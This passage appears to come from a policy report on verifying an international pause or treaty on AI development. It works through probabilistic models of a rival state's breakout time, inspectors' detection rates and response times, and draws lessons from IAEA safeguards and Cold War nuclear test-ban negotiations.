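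Gan's government restarts because the example sets the value of control at four times that of survival without control. Waiting would be better if the chance of catastrophe in a race were above about 53% instead of 40%, or if the two values were swapped. A rival that knew the government would wait would have little reason to fear being caught, and faster monitoring would not deter it unless the government had another response it was willing to use, such as sanctions.

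## From a distribution to detection and response requirements

A planning figure does not yet tell inspectors how quickly they must find a violation, or ministries how quickly they must act on it. Subtracting the response time from the planning figure gives inspectors a deadline, but nobody can promise to meet a deadline against a rival that is hiding. The requirement has to be a probability:

P(D + R < B) ≥ q.

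The chance that detection and response together take less time than breakout must reach an agreed level, q. Choosing q is a political decision. Once a government has made it, the breakout distribution determines how good the monitoring must be.

### Three uncertain times

Detection time depends partly on luck, since a defector might come forward in the first month or never. It also depends on what the rival builds. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a rival would struggle to conceal a site with 100,000 H100e, but that nobody can rule out such a site with full confidence. Methods of detection and concealment also change over time. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that the tools for finding secret nuclear programmes have improved in bursts, usually after a crisis such as the discovery of Iraq's programme in 1991. The tools that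 help a state build in secret improve more steadily, because companies develop them for ordinary customers. If AI monitoring follows the same pattern, a detection time that is realistic when governments sign a treaty may be too optimistic a few years later.

Response time is uncertain because governments have to agree on what to do. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of START verification that separated three tasks: collecting information, judging how much the cheating matters, and having countermeasures ready in time. Governments can judge the cheating only after they detect it, so the judging counts towards response time, and it could easily take longer than the countermeasures.

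The response time also limits what monitoring can achieve. If a response takes 3 months, a breakout in under 3 months succeeds even if inspectors find the violation on the first day. The chance of such a breakout is 0.4% under the illustrative distribution, which has a median of 18 months. If a response takes 6 months, the chance of a breakout too fast to stop rises to 5%, so no monitoring regime could succeed more than 95% of the time.

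### How often inspectors must find something

Suppose the response always takes 3 months and findings arrive at a constant rate of *m* per month. The chance that inspectors have found nothing after *t* months is then e^(−mt). To have a 90% chance of a finding within a window of B − R months, they need

m = ln 10 / (B − R).

The median plan uses the median of 18 months, which leaves a window of 15 months and requires an *m* of about 0.15, or a finding every 6.5 months on average. The 5th-percentile plan uses the 5th percentile of 6 months, which leaves a window of 3 months and requires an *m* of 0.77, or a finding every 1.3 months.

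Both plans give a 90% chance of timely detection if breakout takes exactly as long as the planner assumed. Averaged over the whole distribution, the median plan succeeds about 82% of the time and the 5th-percentile plan about 98%. The median plan falls short of 90% because a window longer than 15 months can raise the chance of timely detection by at most 10 points, while a shorter window can reduce it to zero.

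The failures come mostly from the fast breakouts:

| Breakout takes | Chance | Median plan: chance of this case and failure | 5th-percentile plan: chance of this case and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 3 to 6 months | 4.6% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| 6 to 12 months | 22% | 8.9% | 0.4% |
| 12 to 18 months | 23% | 3.8% | under 0.1% |
| Over 18 months | 50% | 1.5% | under 0.1% |
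| All cases | 100% | 18% | 2.2% |

Breakouts in under 12 months make up 27% of the distribution but cause about 70% of the median plan's failures. Under the 5th-percentile plan, four-fifths of the failures come from breakouts in under 6 months. Faster monitoring therefore brings less and less:

| Overall chance of success | Findings per month | Average time to a finding |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 0.15 | 6.5 months |
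| 90% | 0.25 | 4 months |
| 95% | 0.42 | 2.4 months |
| 98% | 0.77 | 1.3 months |
| 99% | 1.5 | 20 days |

A government that wants 90% overall should choose a rate of 0.25. A planner would get the same rate by planning for a breakout time of about 12 months. That is the 28th percentile, well below the median but twice the 5th percentile.

Inspectors in other fields face the same diminishing returns. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) designs a fleet of spacecraft to check satellites for nuclear warheads, with a 90% chance of detecting a single warhead. The hardest 0.8% of the targets, 67 satellites, would take up 16% of the fleet's effort, so the paper recommends checking those by some other means. A treaty planner could likewise look for another way to deal with the fastest breakouts instead of speeding up all monitoring.

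The constant rate is a simplification, because a secret project is probably easier to spot during construction than afterwards. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that the best way to find a data centre on the seabed is to watch the few yards that can make its pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables. Once the site is running, its heat is hard to detect except in very shallow or calm water. Suppose inspectors have a 60% chance of noticing construction at the start and otherwise find violations at the median plan's rate. The overall chance of failure then drops from 18% to about 7%, roughly the same as if they doubled the monthly rate.

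### Why worst cases do not subtract

A planner might try to avoid all this by putting one cautious value on each quantity and subtracting. Under the 5th-percentile plan, inspectors find 95% of violations within 3.9 months. A cautious margin is then

6 − 3.9 − 3 = −0.9 months.

The regime succeeds 98% of the time, although the negative result suggests that it fails. The subtraction pairs an unusually fast breakout with an unusually slow detection. If the two are independent, the chance of a breakout at least that fast and a detection at least that slow is 1 in 400. This is the stacking error from the worst-case scenarios, applied to the margin.

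Subtracting typical values errs in the other direction, making the plan look safer than it is. The median plan has a median detection time of 4.5 months, so the typical margin is 18 − 4.5 − 3 = 10.5 months, but the plan still fails in nearly one case in five.

An average response time can mislead in the same way. If the response is equally likely to take 1 month or 5, it still averages 3 months, but the 5th-percentile plan's chance of failure rises from 2.2% to 3.4% because slow responses add more failures than quick ones prevent.

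The correct method is to simulate many cases, drawing a value for each of the three times, and count how often the margin is positive. The draws should not always be independent. A rival with many hidden chips would break out sooner but would also have larger buildings to conceal, so short breakout times may go with short detection times, which helps the inspectors. A rival with an excellent secret service might be both fast and hard to find, in which case the regime would fail more often than these figures imply.

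### The nuclear precedent

The IAEA has set requirements of this kind for decades. Its standard agreement states the aim of inspections as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities" of nuclear material (Larrimore 2012, *Timely Detection Under the State-level Concept*). To apply that aim, inspectors need numbers for the amount of material, the time allowed for detection and the probability of detection.

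The current glossary of the IAEA (2022) sets the significant quantity at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. With that much, nobody can exclude the possibility of a bomb. How soon inspectors must act depends on how quickly a state could convert the material into bomb parts. The glossary ties the frequency of most inspections to "timeliness goals". The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary gives these goals in figures, which compare with the conversion times as follows:

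| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| The same, as oxides and other compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

Each detection goal is at least as long as the longest estimate of the conversion time. A state that diverted plutonium metal could have finished the metal parts of a bomb weeks before inspectors were due to detect the diversion, and the goals leave no time for a response. However, the conversion times assume that the state has prepared everything else in advance, so the IAEA combined a very pessimistic assumption about preparation with a lenient one about speed. It could also accept longer detection times for states where it had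 concluded that there was no undeclared material.

For the probability, the glossary gives three common levels, 20%, 50% and 90%. They determine how many items inspectors check. If a store holds *N* items and a cheat would have to tamper with at least *d* of them to obtain a significant quantity, inspectors who accept a chance β of missing the diversion need to check

n = N(1 − β^(1/d)).

If a cheat would have to empty at least five of 100 containers, inspectors need to check 37 for a 90% chance of picking an empty one, 13 for a 50% chance, and 5 for a 20% chance. The true chance of detection may be lower, because inspectors can pick a container that has been tampered with and fail to recognize it.

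These percentages apply to material that a state has declared. They are of little use for estimating how likely inspectors are to find a secret factory, which is the harder problem for an AI treaty. Still, the form of the IAEA's current planning method would suit such a treaty. The IAEA can set a "performance target" for each state, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. An AI treaty could similarly require a 90% chance of detecting 10,000 hidden H100e within six months.

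Inspectors do not always meet their detection goals. FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, reports that in 2000 the IAEA fully met its timeliness goals for plutonium and highly enriched uranium at 85% of the facilities that held them. A planner who uses the goal as the detection time, instead of the inspectors' actual record, will overestimate the margin.

Nuclear experts have also disagreed about what timeliness is for. Jennekens and Lovett (1989), in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, observed that many member states were coming to care less about deterring diversion through the risk of early detection and more about assurance that no diversion had taken place. For AI, the amount of monitoring a government needs depends greatly on whether it wants to deter a breakout or stop one that a rival has begun.

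### Deterring a breakout and preventing one

Gan's model shows how large the difference can be. It uses the same constant rate of findings. In its example, as before, restraint is worth 2.5 units to a country and an unanswered breakout 3.2. If the other side finds the violation in time, it restarts its own programme and both countries race, which is worth only 1. With a chance *p* of timely detection, cheating pays exactly as much as complying when

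p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2 = 2.5, and therefore p = 0.7/2.2 ≈ 32%.

With a response window of 12 months, inspectors reach a 32% chance of detecting cheating in time if they produce 0.032 findings per month. At that rate, the average wait for a finding is 31 months, more than twice the length of the window. A calculating rival would still comply, because a one-in-three risk of ending up in a race outweighs the modest gain from winning. If a rival cheated anyway, it would have a 68% chance of succeeding.

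To hold the chance that a breakout attempt succeeds to 10%, Gan's formula requires (ln 10)/12, or 0.19, findings per month, six times the rate needed for deterrence. Neither country would agree to that rate. The most either would accept is 0.056 per month, which gives a 49% chance of timely detection. At that rate, a 90% chance would require a window of about 41 months.

Deterrence depends on whether the rival expects to gain from cheating, and prevention depends on what happens after it cheats. To combine the two for the illustrative rival, suppose it has Gan's payoffs, knows its own breakout time exactly, and cheats only if it expects to gain. The response again takes 3 months.

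| | Breakout time below which cheating pays | Chance that the rival cheats | Chance of a successful breakout | Chance if the rival always cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median plan | 5.5 months | 4% | 3% | 18% |
| 5th-percentile plan | 3.5 months | 0.7% | 0.6% | 2.2% |

The median plan deters 96% of the possible rivals, so it looks much better on this view, but the rivals it deters are the slow ones, which inspectors would probably have caught anyway. The other 4% are the fastest, and about four-fifths of their attempts succeed.

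Paying only for deterrence would be risky because the 32% comes from payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. If the rival valued an unanswered breakout at 6 units instead of 3.2, deterrence would require a 70% chance of timely detection. For a rival that expected permanent dominance and valued it almost without limit, the figure would approach 100%, and deterring it would be as hard as stopping it. The IAEA is more cautious than Gan about such numbers. In its glossary, the agency expects better detection to deter more but calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable".

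The threat to respond must also be credible. Gan reruns the game with much higher risks, so that a race starting at the beginning of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At those odds, the leader would rather let the follower win than restart, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating. The threat becomes credible only after about six months, once safety research during the pause has made a race less dangerous.

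An intelligence service that secretly reads a rival's messages may catch a breakout in time, but it won't deter a rival that doesn't suspect it. Visible inspections can deter even if they are less thorough than they look. A government that wants both detection and deterrence needs to reveal enough of its monitoring to discourage cheating without showing the rival how to avoid it.

### Four ways to gain margin

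A regime that falls short of its requirement can gain margin if the parties lengthen breakout time, find violations sooner or respond faster. They can also pay for information that narrows the range. The following table compares the first three for the illustrative rival, assuming again that it always cheats:

| Change | Chance of failure, median plan | Chance of failure, 5th-percentile plan |
|---|---|---|
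| None | 18% | 2.2% |
| Cut response time from 3 months to 1.5 | 14% | 0.7% |
| Double the rate of findings | 8% | 1.0% |
| Double every possible breakout time | 5% | 0.2% |

Lengthening breakout time helps most under both plans. Doubling it has the same effect as doubling the rate of findings and halving the response time together, because success depends only on the relative lengths of the breakout, detection and response times. A longer breakout time or a faster response also gives inspectors a chance against some breakouts that would otherwise be over within 3 months, which faster detection alone cannot do.

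The ranking of better detection and faster response depends on the plan. Under the median plan, inspectors are slow, so better detection helps more. Under the 5th-percentile plan, a faster response helps more, because inspectors already find most violations quickly and most of the remaining failures are breakouts that take almost no longer than the response itself. When the lower tail dominates, a planner should therefore lengthen breakout time first, if the parties will accept the limits, and then prepare the response.

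Lengthening breakout time is also hard. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, doubling the time for a rival working entirely on its own would require cutting its chips to a quarter. The effect is weaker still when the rival can borrow the leader's ideas. In Gan's full model, cutting the rival's own research speed by a quarter lengthens a 12-month catch-up time to only 13.5 months, and halving the rate at which the rival absorbs the leader's ideas lengthens it to 14.9 months. Lowering the permitted level of AI could add more time, but it would mean giving up useful systems.

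Which limits work best depends on the kind of breakout. *Additional research for Plan A* reports Tom Davidson's criticism that the extra computing power the plan allows is "dry tinder", because a government could quickly redirect it to forbidden research if the rules collapsed. Limiting chips would reduce that danger. In the discussion below the post, its author replies that the plan restricts algorithms more tightly because they leak to covert projects and chips do not. Both points can be right, because a limit on chips lengthens the time needed for an open dash with declared data centres, while a limit on algorithms mainly lengthens the time needed for a secret project that relies on borrowed ideas. A planner needs a separate breakout distribution for each route, since a limit that lengthens the slower one may leave the faster one unchanged. The author also recommends starting early, because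 covert projects become much more worrying if the deal begins after AI has taken over much of the research.

Inspectors can find violations sooner by adding independent methods. If satellites, customs records and informants each produce 0.1 findings per month, together they produce 0.3. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest rewarding whistleblowers to complement technical methods, and rewards may be particularly useful against small sites that satellites miss. Adding methods helps less if a rival can defeat several at once, for instance by moving the project onto a military base where satellite images show nothing suspicious and nobody informs.

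Preparing a response means deciding in advance which evidence counts, which sanctions follow, and who may order a paused programme to restart. This may be the easiest option, since it requires no access to the rival's laboratories. In Gan's example, cooperation remains worthwhile for almost 19 months if the response is immediate. Each month of delay shortens that period by about four months.

A false alarm could set off a prepared response. The IAEA generally accepts a false-alarm probability of around 1% in its statistical tests. A monthly test with that error rate would have a 45% chance of producing at least one false alarm in five years, and an AI treaty would need tests at many sites. Governments could prepare milder steps for a first alarm, such as an immediate inspection, and save the restart for a confirmed alarm. The time needed to confirm the alarm would then count towards detection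 time.

Information differs from the other three because it has no effect until somebody acts on it. If analysts learn how many chips the rival has hidden and the monitoring stays the same, the average chance of failure stays the same too. They have only found out which part of the distribution they are in. The benefit comes from adjusting the regime:

| What analysts learn about hidden chips | New 5th percentile of breakout time | Average time to a finding that the 5th-percentile plan now requires |
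|---|---|---|
| Few (slow end of that input's 90% range) | 14 months | 5 months |
| As many as expected | 7.5 months | 1.9 months |
| Many (fast end of that range) | 3.9 months | 12 days |

In the first two cases, the government can safely spend less on monitoring. In the last, monitoring alone is unlikely to be enough, so the government needs tighter limits or a faster response. Koopmanschap and Barten's work suggests starting with untraced chips. They estimate that roughly a million chips are unaccounted for, excluding those that analysts can already trace or probably could. This puts a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, and every further chip that analysts trace lowers it.

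Information about the fastest breakouts is more useful than information about typical ones. If the analyst gives a 10% chance to the leap model, which has a median of 6 months, and leaves the rate of findings unchanged, the 5th-percentile plan's chance of failure rises from 2.2% to about 4%. The leap model accounts for more than half of those failures. Research into whether a small laboratory could make such a leap would address that risk directly, while a better count of chips would barely affect it.

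The analysts' record also matters, because they may understate their errors. If their squared errors are really twice as large as they state, the median plan's chance of success falls from 82% to 77%, and the 5th-percentile plan's from 98% to 93%. The 5th-percentile plan is still much safer, but its chance of failure triples because it relies most on the part of the distribution that analysts can check least.

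## Who sets the accepted risk, and when the margin is revised

For the illustrative rival, the median plan leaves an 18% chance that the response comes too late, and the 5th-percentile plan leaves 2.2%. Calculation cannot determine which risk is acceptable. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice in 1963, when they tried to ban all nuclear tests but could not agree on how many inspections to allow.

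### Three inspections or seven

Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, explain that Washington at first wanted 20 visits a year to the Soviet Union, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified seismic events. The Kennedy administration later thought eight to ten would deter cheating. Time's *Test Ban Chronology* reports that the demand fell to seven in February 1963, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, often said that three were enough and that more would amount to spying.

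The original quota implies about 100 unidentified events a year. Suppose the Soviet Union had hidden five tests among them and inspectors had picked sites at random:

| Inspections a year | Chance of visiting at least one of the five hidden tests |
|---|---|
| 3 | 14% |
| 7 | 31% |
| 20 | 68% |

Real inspectors would have done better by starting with the most suspicious events. But neither government could use seismology to determine whether a 14% risk of exposure would deter cheating, or whether the remaining danger was worth accepting. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) calls each side's number a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept.

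Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, made that judgment by weighing the treaty's acknowledged danger against the danger of having no treaty, which he thought was greater. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distrusted the verification and also wanted to keep testing, so they had less reason to accept any given risk. Similarly, a government that expects a ruinous race without a treaty might tolerate an 18% chance of responding late to an AI breakout, while one that expects to win the race might not.

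After two informal conversations without an interpreter, the Soviets believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered two to four inspections, while Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. According to the newspaper report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, the West then suggested a pool of 30 inspections over seven years, an average of just over four a year. In July Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three, and the treaty that followed banned tests everywhere except underground.

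### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

In *The Politics of Verification*, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher studies test-ban talks from the Eisenhower to the Clinton administration. She finds that the dominant American assumptions about verification shaped domestic debates in ways that hindered stable agreement. As Daley summarizes her history, technical evidence narrows the plausible answers, because instruments have detection limits and known false-alarm rates, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate.

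One dispute was over muffling a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a test ban stressed the assumptions that made cheating easy, while supporters stressed how hard the method would be to carry out and what would happen to a government caught using it.

American officials have since used two standards, neither of which contains a number. In the 1970s they required "adequate" verification. In *SALT II*, a paper on a treaty to limit nuclear missiles and bombers, Milburn and Watman (1979) define this as verification that makes timely discovery likely enough "to deter a significant violation". Milburn and Watman argue that a new Soviet weapon would have to pass through four visible stages, from development to deployment. Even if the United States had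 only a 50% chance of noticing each stage, the weapon would escape notice about 6% of the time. This calculation treats the stages as independent. If a country that could hide one stage could hide them all, the figure would be 50%.

The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" verification with "effective" verification, a stricter test that emphasized on-site inspection, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) breaks "effectively verifiable" into three questions. Can the United States and its allies detect cheating better than a cheat can hide it? Does the treaty meet American needs, given the other parties' record and the consequences of a violation? Are there remedies that would reverse the damage in time? The last question is close to the condition D + R < B, but it doesn't specify how probable success must be.

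Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, thinks nobody can say in the abstract or in advance how good verification needs to be. Even comparing past treaties requires a value judgement. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) scored the verification in 31 agreements on six features, and the rankings change when a reader weights the features differently.

Vague standards also let people oppose an agreement without admitting it. *The politics of verification*, a chapter from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, cites Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator in the first missile talks. President Nixon told him to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Smith thought Nixon must have known the Soviets would almost certainly refuse.

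A stated probability would not stop such tactics, but it would let officials quantify what they demand. For the illustrative rival, an official who insists on 99% success instead of 98% is asking for findings about twice as often, and other officials can ask whether the extra percentage point justifies that.

### Access and secrets

Daley applies this history to an imagined agreement under which the United States and China must declare any AI training run above a set amount of computation. Monitors might check a declaration by asking for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the training, and could then learn how fast a country can mobilize its computing power and which sites do military work.

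A government that fears spying will restrict monitors' access, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Critics in the rival country use that uncertainty to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and makes the first government more afraid of spying. Better AI can speed up this cycle. It helps monitors find forbidden training runs, but it also helps them extract secrets from harmless-looking records, including ones they stored years earlier.

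In the illustrative distribution of breakout time, the rival's hidden computing power and the quality of its research methods account for 64% of the variance. The rival could narrow the range by revealing both, but it has strong reasons to keep them secret.

A rival's refusal to allow inspectors in is also weak evidence of a fast breakout, because the rival may be hiding weakness rather than strength. Khrushchev, who refused inspections, wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered that the Soviet Union was "in a relatively weak position".

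Daley's remedy is to design monitoring to show whether a country is complying and as little else as possible, and to let that country check what monitors collected and kept. He notes that researchers have reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but have not shown that this would work against a hostile state across a whole treaty.

The cycle can also run the other way. Under New START, a later treaty on nuclear weapons, Russia and the United States each allowed up to 18 inspections a year, and Ifft reports that both used their full quotas. However, they inspected the destruction of weapons less often than before, partly because an earlier treaty had built trust. The earlier treaty came at the end of the Cold War, but an AI agreement might have to begin during a race.

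### What publishing a range does

If a government publishes the illustrative range, opponents of the treaty will quote the lower end, 6 months, and supporters will quote the median, 18 months. Both figures are accurate, but a reader who sees only one will be misled.

This dispute remains even if a government publishes a single figure. A government that announces "12 months" has chosen the 27th percentile of the same distribution, even if it doesn't say so. Critics will then attack the assumptions behind the figure, as they did with the Iran deal, and an argument about how much risk to accept will look like an argument about centrifuges or chips. If the government publishes a range, officials can at least see when they agree about the rival and disagree only about how much risk to accept.

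A distribution also offers some defence against what Daley calls "killer amendments", technical objections meant to sink an agreement. An opponent can always think of another way to cheat, and one faster route is enough to discredit an agreement that claims to rest on a worst case. With a distribution, the opponent has to say how likely the new route is. For example, giving the leap model a 2% chance raises the 5th-percentile plan's risk of failure from 2.2% to about 2.6%, and officials can decide whether that increase matters. The opponent may still insist on 30%, and nobody can prove that figure wrong.

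The rival will read the publication too. From a wide range, it can infer that outsiders do not know how many chips it has hidden. Publishing a planning figure is more dangerous, because a rival that knows it can finish sooner than that figure learns that it would probably win. A government could publish its range and the level of risk it accepts, which its own legislature needs to see, and keep secret how it finds violations.

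### Private estimates and joint tests

Each government also estimates the other's breakout time privately, and knows much more about itself than about its rival. Suppose Country A thinks Country B's median breakout time is 12 months, while B believes its own is 30. With the illustrative spread, the 5th percentiles are 4 and 10 months respectively. If a response takes three months, A thinks inspectors have one month to detect a breakout and B thinks they have seven. A will ask for findings seven times as often as B considers necessary, and B may conclude that A's real aim is to spy. B could correct A's estimate only by revealing the information it is trying to protect.

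Daley proposes that the two sides test monitoring methods together before their positions harden. They would agree on the kinds of cheating to test and have independent teams repeat the work. A panel that both sides trust would keep sensitive methods secret but release its conclusions and uncertainty ranges. Such tests could show how often monitors notice a hidden training run, and how much they learn by accident. Because the tests could not show how good a rival's secret research is, they would reduce uncertainty about detection time much more than about breakout time.

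The test-ban talks began with a joint study of this kind. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc experts concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year. But the report was unclear about who would staff the posts and who would decide when to inspect. New American data then suggested, wrongly as it turned out, that the experts had overestimated how well the posts could tell tests from earthquakes, and the talks stalled. A shared baseline can start negotiations, but the parties also need a procedure for revising it when new evidence appears.

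That procedure should define in advance what each result would mean. SIPRI describes a scheme in which a country moves missile launchers among many shelters and opens some at random for satellites to inspect. Suppose an honest country has 100 launchers in 1,000 shelters and a cheating one has 150. If the country opens 40 shelters, satellites should see about four launchers if it is honest and six if it is cheating. A count of five is about equally likely either way, so a trusting government will correctly say that it fits compliance and a suspicious one will correctly say that it fits cheating.

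### A window that shrinks

Even a margin that everybody accepts at signing will change. In Gan's model of a pause, the follower's catch-up time keeps falling because computing power doubles every six months. The table shows how this affects the monitoring needed for deterrence. The fourth column gives the chance of timely detection if monitors keep working at the rate that was just sufficient on the first day.

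| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Chance of timely detection at the starting rate | Value of cooperating, after paying for deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 32% | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.0374 | 28% | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 24% | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 20% | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 17% | 0.70 |

Deterrence requires a 32% chance of timely detection throughout, so the starting rate of monitoring becomes too low almost immediately. More monitoring can restore deterrence, but racing is worth 1 to each country in this example, and the value of cooperation falls to that level at month 18.9, when catch-up time is down to 6.89 months. By month 24 cooperation is worth less than racing, and both countries would rather race than keep up the extra monitoring.

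This date depends on the inputs. If computing power doubled every three months, the date would be month 10.9. If the follower got 41% rather than 81% of its initial progress from borrowed ideas, and did more of its own research, the date would be month 2.5. If both countries committed to the same safety research and verified it, cooperation would become more valuable and last until month 25.5.

The same trend can be applied to the illustrative distribution. Suppose every possible breakout time shrinks in the proportion Gan calculates, while monitoring stays the same and a response still takes three months:

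| Months into the agreement | 5th percentile of breakout time | Chance of failure, median plan | Chance of failure, 5th-percentile plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | 18% | 2.2% |
| 12 | 4.3 months | 29% | 6% |
| 24 | 2.9 months | 45% | 15% |

A government that accepted a 2.2% risk at signing would be running a 15% risk two years later without having decided to. To get back to 2.2% after one year, inspectors would need a finding every 10 days on average instead of every 39. After two years, no amount of monitoring could bring the risk back to 2.2%, because almost 6% of breakouts would take less than the three months needed to respond.

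### A rule for revising the margin

Gan suggests a detection standard that tightens over time, public review dates or an earlier scheduled restart. The parties could combine these by fixing the accepted risk at signing, instead of the number of inspections. At each review, a joint panel would update the breakout distribution from a short list of indicators and work out how much monitoring keeps the risk at the agreed level. An invented version might look like this:

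| Indicator | Effect on the estimate | Step agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power doubles | Breakout times fall by about 15%, as in Gan's first six months | More inspections, or no new chips |
| A new method trains the same model with half the computation | Breakout times fall by an amount the panel estimates | A lower limit on training runs |
| Analysts trace half of the missing chips | The 5th percentile rises | Fewer inspections |
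| A rehearsed response takes five months instead of three | Breakout times do not change, but inspectors lose two months | Simpler procedures, or more inspections |

A standard set at one review has to last until the next, so the panel should base it on the breakout time it expects at the end of that period. With reviews every six months, the monitoring of Gan's follower would have to be designed from the first day for a catch-up time of 10.3 months, not 12.

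Frequent reviews also matter for the other indicators. Daley points out that more efficient training could let a run below the limit produce a capability the limit was supposed to prevent. He argues that AI would need much shorter cycles than the two decades an international group of scientists spent developing and testing methods for the later comprehensive test ban. Finke recommends an initial term of five years with a possible two-year extension. Under Gan's assumptions, that would be far too long without reviews, although Finke's term applies to a limit on training runs, not a complete pause.

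Governments may not follow such a schedule even if they sign it. In 1961 Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, argued that inspection should increase as nuclear arsenals shrink, because a few hidden weapons matter more when there are fewer legal ones. By his reasoning, demands for verification should have eased as arsenals grew over the next two decades, but they became stricter. SIPRI suggests that suspicion grew along with the arsenals. If growing computing power has the same effect, governments will ask for more inspections than the breakout estimate alone would justify.

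### Manipulation and withdrawal

An automatic rule gives each party a reason to influence the indicators. A government that wants to see inside a rival's laboratories could exaggerate the number of missing chips to trigger inspections. A government that wants to avoid inspections could hide an efficient training method that would also shorten its own breakout time. Finke raises a similar worry about rules for relaxing an AI agreement, because someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could stage harmful AI incidents.

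Parties can also exploit known dates. Finke warns that developers who expect an agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing to race. A party that knows inspections will tighten in month 12 could likewise move its chips in month 11. Surprise inspections between reviews would make such a move riskier, and using several independent indicators would make the result harder to manipulate.

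A government could also leave when the rule starts to harm its interests. Finke thinks that states will want a way out because their views of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly, and that they are more likely to cheat if an agreement leaves them too little freedom. Russia suspended its participation in New START before the treaty expired, accusing the United States of breaking it. A party to an AI treaty could similarly claim that tightening the rule breached the treaty.

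Negotiating each change separately would avoid an automatic trigger but would reopen the 1963 dispute at every review. The old standard would stay in force until the parties agreed, which would benefit any party planning to cheat. As a compromise, the parties could agree on the schedule and a ceiling together, so that each government knows at signing the most access it will ever have to grant.

In Gan's example such a ceiling exists, because neither country will pay for more than 0.056 findings per month. Both would leave if the rule kept tightening after month 18.9, but cheating would become worthwhile if it stopped there. The parties therefore need to decide at signing what happens when monitoring reaches its limit. They could stop installing chips some months earlier, which would slow the fall in breakout time, or set a date before month 18.9 on which both restart.
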